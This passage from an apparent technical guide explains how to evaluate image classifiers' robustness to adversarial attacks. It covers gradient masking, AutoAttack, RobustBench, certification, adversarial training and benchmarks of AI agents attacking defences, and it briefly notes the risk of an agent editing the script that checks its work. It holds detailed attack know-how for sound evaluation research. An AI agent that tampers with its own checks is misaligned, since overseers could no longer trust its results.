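The researchers used 20,000 random changes per step, with a standard deviation equal to the budget. The paper describes this as a finite-difference method like the one above, although its printed formula averages ordinary gradients instead. With 100 steps, the attack needed about two million evaluations per image. It reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0%, and on the adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adding k-Winners-Take-All had therefore made adversarial training much less effective.

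The final attack is still gradient ascent, with a better estimate of the gradient. The researchers recommend keeping adaptive attacks this simple because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. They also conclude that nobody can fully automate the process, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### Automated failure indicators

Software can still detect many of the common failures. Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators, each with a suggested fix.

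| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or produces an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a failed point | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | the best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | more steps or larger ones |
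| Transfer failure | the attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the budget | another loss |

To test for unstable predictions, the tester measures the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_{100}$ at random points within an L2 distance of 0.001:

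$$V = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|\right)$$

If the loss is 0.40 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.06 on average, $V$ is 15% and the indicator triggers.

The indicator for incomplete optimisation divides the improvement in the last ten steps by the total improvement over the run, and triggers when this ratio reaches 1%. In Pintor and colleagues' version, the attack minimises its loss, so an improvement is a fall in the loss. If the best loss falls from 2.00 to 0.50 over the run, including a fall from 0.53 to 0.50 in the last ten steps, the ratio is 0.03/1.50, or 2%, so the attack should run for longer.

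The tester checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a small sample before starting the full attack, and checks the next three indicators in the table after it finishes. If none of them triggers and the attack has failed, the tester tries an unconstrained attack on a sample.

These indicators are useful for routine testing, but they miss some failures. For example, PGD may settle into a cycle, as it did in Doldo and colleagues' experiments. The best loss then stops improving, so the indicator for incomplete optimisation does not flag the run.

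### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Masking can still produce impressive results on a standard test. For example, in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported that their defence, which used no adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 percentage points above the best specialised defence at the time.

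The model in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifies several noisy copies of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It also makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often affects earlier layers less. A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or $k$th-highest score for each class instead of the average used in an ordinary ensemble.

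Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to think the model was robust. When they altered images to raise the score for a class, the changes often looked like that class to a person. Robust models often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found strong signs of masking before they built a new attack. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, and most of them disappeared when the researchers fixed the model's random choices. They also gave the model a new final layer, trained so that every test input had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should succeed on all of these inputs, but the original evaluation's attack succeeded on only 60%.

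They then strengthened the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, tested on the real model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with longer runs, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

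Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while building the adversarial examples lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10, more than any other stage. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, slightly less than switching from AutoAttack to PGD with 500 steps did. As the image changes, CrossMax can select a score from a different layer, which makes it hard to attack using gradients. All of these techniques were several years old. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readable changes to an image are not reliable evidence of robustness.

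The first version of Zhang and colleagues' reply wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The change grew by about 8 pixel levels per round and could reach 160. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table shows their corrected figures. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate script.

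Fort still considers the defence meaningfully robust and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. He also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of classes, and most people chose "road", as the model had. For some images, this is a fair objection to the perturbation budget. But even if the true figure is somewhat above 20%, the original evaluation greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

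### Vulnerable models that pass the checks

PGD results can pass most of these checks and still overstate a model's robustness, as they did for one network that Gomes tested. The network was trained normally except for a limit on the size of the weight gradients, and its clean accuracy was 93.0%. Accuracy fell to 54.0% under FGSM, 41.0% under a black-box attack and 11.5% under PGD, so PGD was stronger than both the single-step attack and the attack without gradients. Doubling the budget reduced accuracy under PGD to 4.0%, and removing the budget limit reduced it to zero. These results pass four of Athalye and colleagues' five checks, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% at the original budget. Gomes did class the network as masked, using a checklist that also counts a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks as a warning sign.

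A published defence called Feature Scatter was harder to judge. Its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under a black-box attack, and it fell to zero when the perturbation budget was unlimited. The clearest sign of trouble was that doubling the budget lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, compared with 26 points for another published model trained with extra unlabelled images. Feature Scatter had the higher accuracy of the two under PGD, but under AutoAttack it had 39.0% and the other model had 57.0%.

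Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not pass them all. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program is free of bugs.

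## Adding attacks of a different kind

Running a second attack after PGD is informative only if that attack could succeed where PGD failed. It should therefore rely on something different, such as another model's gradients, the model's scores or labels, or the distance to the decision boundary.

Croce and Hein's tests of CIFAR-10 defences show how much this can matter. One network used k-Winners-Take-All, the defence whose outputs jump when the input barely changes. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%, which Auto-PGD reduced to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with a targeted DLR loss. FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, did not reduce accuracy at all. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. On another defence, targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 0.53%, but Square Attack reduced it only to 71.43%. Running only one of these attacks could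 have badly misled an owner about one of the two networks.

Different attacks also fool different images. On a third network, the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy, but only 29.35% of the images were still classified correctly under all four attacks. The tester should combine results image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. Averaging the accuracies would be a mistake, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works.

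### What each kind catches

A transfer attack runs PGD on a different model and tests the altered images on the owner's model. The other model should do the same task but leave out whatever may be masking the gradients, such as a rounding step. If its adversarial examples work better than those from running PGD directly on the owner's model, the gradients of the owner's model are misleading. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found in *RobustBench* that adversarial examples built on ordinary networks transferred well to both ordinary and robust ones. Examples built on robust networks transferred well to other robust networks but poorly to ordinary ones, so an ordinary network is the safer choice for building them.

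Score-based attacks use the model's output scores but not its gradients. Square Attack picks a random square in the image, changes its colours by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead. The first squares cover about 80% of the image, and later ones are smaller. These changes are large enough to cross flat or jagged parts of the loss surface where a gradient is zero or misleading. But the search depends on how the scores respond to each change, so it works poorly if the model rounds its scores heavily or adds random noise to them.

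A label-only attack uses only the predicted class. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) explains that Boundary Attack starts from a point in the wrong class and moves in small steps, using the labels to find the decision boundary. Suppose the original picture is a dog and the starting point is a truck. If the model labels their midpoint a truck, the line from the dog to the midpoint must cross a boundary. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attack can then search nearby for a crossing closer to the original picture.

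Label-only attacks work even when a model hides its scores or is so confident that they barely change, but each query gives little information. Croce and colleagues note that RayS, a leading label-only attack at the time, tended to leave models with higher accuracy than even the defences' original evaluations reported.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack does this by minimising

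$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x'),\ 0\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises a correct answer. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1 however the attack varies $w$. The attack runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, since the model still answers correctly if $c$ is too small and the change is bigger than necessary if $c$ is too large.

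FAB treats the boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $t$ as locally flat. Ignoring the pixel range, the L∞ distance to that flat boundary is:

$$d \approx \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\rVert_1}$$

If the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 100, the estimated distance is 0.02, or about 5 pixel levels. FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, estimates the boundary again from there, and keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. Because it finds a distance for each image, one run can cover many budgets. FAB is less suitable for randomised models because its points lie so close to the boundary that small random variation can restore the correct answer.

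### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB and Square Attack to make AutoAttack. Its settings are the same for every model, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing a poor step size. The attacks run in order, each only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. The table shows the number of passes through the network for an image on which every attack fails.

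| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | 9 of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 of 100 steps | at least 900 | at least 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | at least 6,900 | at least 1,900 |

The total is at least 8,800 passes, compared with 2,000 for PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts. Most of the extra passes are Square Attack's queries, which need no gradient. An image that the first attack breaks needs only about 200 passes.

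The targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes. For a two-class detector, the owner can instead run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and a margin loss, then add FAB and Square Attack.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack in 2020 on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation, which had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps for each image that remained correctly classified.

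The individual attacks varied much more in reliability. The table shows how often each attack improved on the published figure, and how far it fell behind the best single attack on the model where it did worst.

| Attack | Models with lower accuracy than published | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
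| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable attack overall, but Square Attack matched or beat every other attack on all nine MNIST models. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%.

Croce and Hein changed the procedure for six models with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, shortened Square Attack to 1,000 iterations and left out FAB. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests of these models, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

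AutoAttack remains the usual choice, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for measuring robustness. An owner who only needs to rank many candidate models may be able to use a faster screening test. Talluri reports that one such measure, about 30 times faster, ranked models with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81 against AutoAttack. If there are no ties, the two put at least about 90% of pairs in the same order. Researchers had validated the measure only on convolutional networks, and it does not produce the adversarial examples needed to support a robust accuracy figure.

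### Why AutoAttack is only a minimum test

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as "the minimal test for any new defense". In their own results, AutoAttack left the k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.50% accuracy, but running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced this to 7.40%. The adaptive attack described earlier reduced it further. AutoAttack had exposed most of the original overestimate of robustness, but its fixed settings could not fully exploit this network's weakness.

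Randomised and multi-part defences can make AutoAttack overestimate robustness by much more, as Zhang and colleagues showed for "Ensemble everything everywhere". But *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes randomised ensembles of diverse models that resisted ordinary PGD but not AutoAttack.

Talluri lists more recent problems. Defences that use a diffusion model to clean images before classification looked strong until researchers computed their gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs. The Margin Decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by handling cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient. This imbalance can affect deterministic models too, so AutoAttack may not be sufficient even for a classifier that contains no randomness.

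In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large because a simple detector can spot the altered images. They attacked networks without adversarial training and trained a random forest to recognise changes in the images' frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught all of AutoAttack's images, but missed 43% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, both minimum-distance attacks.

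AutoAttack's images also became easier to detect at higher resolution. The detector missed 11% of those made from ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and 4.3% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical vision systems.

The detection results do not show that AutoAttack overstates a classifier's vulnerability within the budget. Ordinary PGD at 8/255 was just as easy to detect on CIFAR-10, so the problem is not specific to AutoAttack. Minimum-distance attacks have an advantage in this comparison because an undefended network usually fails under a much smaller change than the budget allows. Lorenz and colleagues also repeated the AutoAttack tests at smaller budgets and still found its changes too conspicuous. But none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, as it would be in an end-to-end test. Carlini and Wagner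 bypassed ten detection methods in 2017 with attacks designed to evade them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites the same criticism as one reason for using FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack. The other is that AutoAttack pushed nearly all the ordinary models below 10% accuracy, leaving little difference to compare. Reducing the budget would separate such models better. A weaker attack at the same budget can also spread out the scores, but some of the spread may come from the attack failing on certain models.

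### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures, and they test each model at the usual perturbation budgets for its dataset. The later version of the 2020 paper describes more than 120 evaluations and a library of more than 80 models that others can download.

The leaderboard for these attacks accepts only models that meet three technical conditions:

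- their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero;
- they give the same output every time for the same input;
- they do not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

Thermometer encoding fails the first condition, random resizing fails the second, and Defense-GAN fails the third. Such models often need an attack designed for them. Croce and colleagues accept that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable measurements of fewer defences to unreliable measurements of all. They plan to lift the restrictions if a dependable standard test becomes available.

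A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the model's weights, which the maintainers can keep private. They may temporarily list a result without the weights as unverified, and may remove it if the weights do not arrive.

AutoAttack warns when a model appears to break the technical conditions. It also warns when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks, since that suggests a problem with the gradients. A warning is a reason to try an adaptive attack, but a run without warnings does not prove that the measurement is right.

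RobustBench's maintainers regard standard and adaptive attacks as complementary. They say adaptive evaluations are time-consuming and cannot be standardised, but they invite outsiders to submit them. The leaderboard lists any lower accuracy found this way in a separate column as the best known figure. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in the 2020 paper, an additional targeted attack lowered AutoAttack's result by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. All three models used forms of adversarial training, on which AutoAttack is usually dependable.

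Croce and colleagues also say that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because real attackers may make other kinds of changes. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Certification gives the other bound

Certification, also called verification, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot do. Two common methods are bound propagation and randomised smoothing.

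Bound propagation calculates how far each value inside the network could move. In the simplest version, every input value starts as an interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of the intervals become:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b \qquad\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The calculation continues through every layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the predicted class.

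The intervals can be too wide because they ignore how values depend on one another. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the correct class's logit is $2x$, and the other class's logit is $x + 0.3$. The correct class's logit is always higher by at least 0.1. But this method computes separate intervals of 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.7 to 0.9, and because they overlap, it cannot certify the answer. More precise methods track how both logits depend on $x$, but they require more computation.

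Randomised smoothing creates a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58, enough for the usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5. With $p = 0.90$, it is only 0.32. Since the tester estimates $p$ from a sample, the certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the owner has to deploy that version and pay for the extra predictions.

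Smoothing is much less useful for the usual L∞ budget, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Certifying that distance with $\sigma = 0.25$ would require the classifier to give the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. Adding more noise relaxes this requirement but makes the images harder to classify.

In 2020, Croce and Hein gave lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for an MNIST network trained for certification. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, a verifier had proved 93.32% of the test images robust, and 93.96% survived AutoAttack. Out of 10,000 images, 9,332 were certified, 604 were misclassified either without an attack or under one, and only 64 remained undecided. The network's original evaluation had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which would have left 306 undecided, so most of that earlier gap came from a weak attack rather than from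 the limits of the proof.

Few networks have such close bounds. Croce and colleagues note that certification often greatly underestimates robustness, especially for models that were not trained to be certified. In 2020, provable defences were still well behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Certification software can also contain errors, and Talluri cites a test suite that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers. If an attack finds a valid adversarial example for a certified image, either the proof or its implementation is wrong.

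### How far AI agents can run the tests

AI agents can already write and run standard attacks, but breaking an unfamiliar defence is harder for them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. For each defence, an agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to produce adversarial examples. The attack succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its accuracy on the clean images.

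The benchmark's specialised agent worked in four stages: running the model on an image, making it differentiable, trying FGSM and extending the attack to PGD. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published defences, respectively. It often could not translate complicated preprocessing into differentiable code. In one case, it replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which gave PGD no useful direction. When the gradients were masked, it never found the right fix. None of the models tested could attack any of the 16 defences written in the old TensorFlow 1 library.

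Later models did much better. In the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. These scores are well over a year old and probably understate what current models can do. But the success criterion was fairly generous, since reducing accuracy from 90% to 44% counted as a break even if a better attack could have reduced it to zero.

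By July 2026, some agents could reliably follow a written test plan. Eniolade gave three models instructions for testing small medical classifiers, including an FGSM attack through a substitute model and a simplified boundary attack. The agents wrote the code, ran it and reported the results without help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o completed 11 correctly, and its failures included an empty report and an arithmetic error in the final score. The plan specified each attack, so the experiment did not test whether the agents could recognise masking or design a better attack.

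Agents can also improve attack algorithms when they have existing ones to build on. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 earlier methods, but the agents did much worse without access to those methods' code. For an image classifier, an owner can give an agent working versions of PGD and AutoAttack to improve. The agent should not be able to edit the script that checks its altered images.

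## What the results reveal about a model

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without comparing it to the same model's accuracy at other budgets and to the results of models trained differently.

### One complete evaluation

*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, an August 2026 study by Dhairysheel Durgule, uses three versions of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network has two convolutional layers and an output layer, with about 50,000 weights. Durgule trained one version on unaltered images only. For the other two, half of the training loss came from unaltered images and half from PGD examples, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 for one version and 0.2 for the other.

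Durgule then attacked all 10,000 test images with 20-step PGD from three random starts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With PGD examples at 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| With PGD examples at 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The network with ordinary training had the highest clean accuracy of the three, but it classified none of the 10,000 images correctly under attack. Training on PGD examples lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 7.2 points.

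Protection also depended on the training budget. The network trained at 0.1 withstood the attack on 7,298 images at that budget, but on only 835 when the budget doubled. The two PGD-trained networks are 2.3 points apart at 0.1 and almost 60 points apart at 0.2, so an owner who tested only at 0.1 would think they were almost equally robust. Training lowers the loss for perturbations within the training budget, but nothing in the procedure keeps it low for larger ones. Mądry and colleagues found a similar limit: their MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. Testing at several budgets, including some above the training budget, will expose such a drop.

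A model trained to resist attacks under one norm may not resist attacks under another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes attacks that can change up to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by any amount. A RobustBench network trained to resist L2 changes kept about 6% to 14% accuracy under several of these attacks. A smaller network trained against changes to a limited number of pixels kept more than 30%.

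Durgule also recorded the average loss during one PGD run at a budget of 0.1, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The losses of the two PGD-trained networks rose along similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Because the networks' robust accuracy differs by 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness. But that gap appears at a budget of 0.2, while the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies are also close. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that average loss at one budget does not predict accuracy at a larger one.

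Steps to failure, the number of steps before the first wrong answer, separated the networks more clearly in Durgule's plots. The ordinary network mostly failed after a single step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at steps spread over the run, while many images survived to the end on the network trained at 0.2. However, the accuracy table limits how much the distributions for these last two networks can differ. At a budget of 0.1, about 85% of correctly classified images survived even three runs on the network trained at 0.1, compared with 89% on the network trained at 0.2. Steps to failure can therefore add detail about the images that fail, but it can't replace measuring accuracy at 0.2.

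An attack can follow a steadier path against a less robust network. Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one.

The study covers one dataset, one small architecture and one attack, PGD. AutoAttack might lower the robust accuracy of both PGD-trained networks.

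### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, the attack (the maximisation) and the training (the minimisation) alternate:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image.
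3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch.

Line 3 holds the altered images fixed, even though a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this shortcut. If the attack has found the highest loss in the ball, slightly adjusting the perturbation makes almost no further difference to the loss, so the weight gradient at that point is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. But Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

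"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with only seven PGD steps per image and no restarts, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Each weight update still needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

Using FGSM in line 2 can leave the network vulnerable to PGD. But Mądry and colleagues found it a reasonable choice at smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss was often close enough to linear that both attacks found similar examples.

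A robust classifier also needs more capacity than an ordinary one, meaning a larger network that can represent more complicated functions. It has to put the whole ball around each training image on the correct side of the decision boundary, not just the image itself. A straight boundary that separates the images may cut through many of the balls.

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training. They started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training made even the small networks accurate, but small networks trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3 gave every image the same label. As the size increased, the loss on adversarial examples fell. An owner whose adversarially trained model performs badly on clean images may therefore want to try a larger network before giving up on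 the method.

Larger networks still lose some clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training.

### Current benchmark levels

As of July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench under the usual L∞ budget had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. These figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between each robust model and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

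| Benchmark | Models | Best model, clean | Best model, robust | Average robust | Clean accuracy against matched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 53.44 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 76.36 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 32.12 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 |

The best L∞ model misclassifies about 640 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without any attack. AutoAttack causes errors on about 1,830 more, roughly one in five of the images the model had classified correctly.

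The table's figures for lost clean accuracy are less certain than they appear, because for about half of the robust models Bunzel found no published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture and used a close relative instead. Using only exact matches changes the average loss from 7.59 to 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, and from 17.47 to 13.96 on CIFAR-100. The best L2 model scored 0.17 points higher than its match, but that match was a different and much shallower network, so the result does not show that the model became robust without losing accuracy. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 L∞ models also used extra training data, which may make the loss look smaller.

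However, the averages include models published as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 L∞ models average 93.65% clean accuracy, only about two points below the 95.34% and 96.0% that Bunzel uses as references for the usual large architectures.

Gilmer and colleagues' point about how often attackers appear applies to this trade too. Suppose an ordinary model always fails under attack, and a robust one has the average CIFAR-10 L∞ figures, with 7.59 points less clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. If every error costs the same, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter at least a fraction $p$ of the inputs:

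$$7.59\,(1-p) = 53.44\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.12$$

At 12%, the number of extra mistakes on ordinary inputs equals the number of attacks prevented. This threshold would be much lower if a successful attack did more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Bunzel points out that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best recent work. It is also a poor guide to what a small network can achieve. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common smaller architecture, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy was 85.04% on clean images, 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

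They then compared several modules that rescale or suppress values inside the network. The table shows three of them, with accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with PGD training | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| With CAS module | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| With CIFS module | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| With the new A3 module | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

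CAS and CIFS raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent benefit came from making PGD less effective. An owner who compares two training methods with PGD alone could easily choose the less robust model.

### Linearity and fragile features

The linear explanation, proposed alongside FGSM, is that many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the network's output. It doesn't explain why training produces networks so sensitive to those particular changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks rely on fragile patterns because these patterns help predict the class.

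They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

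A useful feature that fails the second test is fragile. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the model from using it, because relying on any feature that predicts the label can lower the training loss.

Ilyas and colleagues study a simplified problem in which each class follows a normal distribution. In an example with two input values, the first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second value is smaller, but its sign gives the correct class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, so it gives the second 40 times the weight of the first.

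An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.15 can move the second value's average from +0.1 to −0.05, which then points to the wrong class. The table shows the best linear classifier's accuracy, in per cent, for each budget.

| Classifier | Clean | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 99 | 91 | 30 |
| Best for a budget of 0.05 | 98 | 92 | 44 |
| Best for a budget of 0.15 | 84 | 83 | 80 |

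The classifier for a budget of 0.05 still uses the second value, because an attack of that size only halves the value's average. Using the second value is also why this classifier fails at 0.15. The classifier for 0.15 ignores the second value, which lowers clean accuracy by 15 points. The example is linear, so the linear explanation also applies. The attack works because the large weight magnifies a small change, and the features explanation adds the reason the weight is so large.

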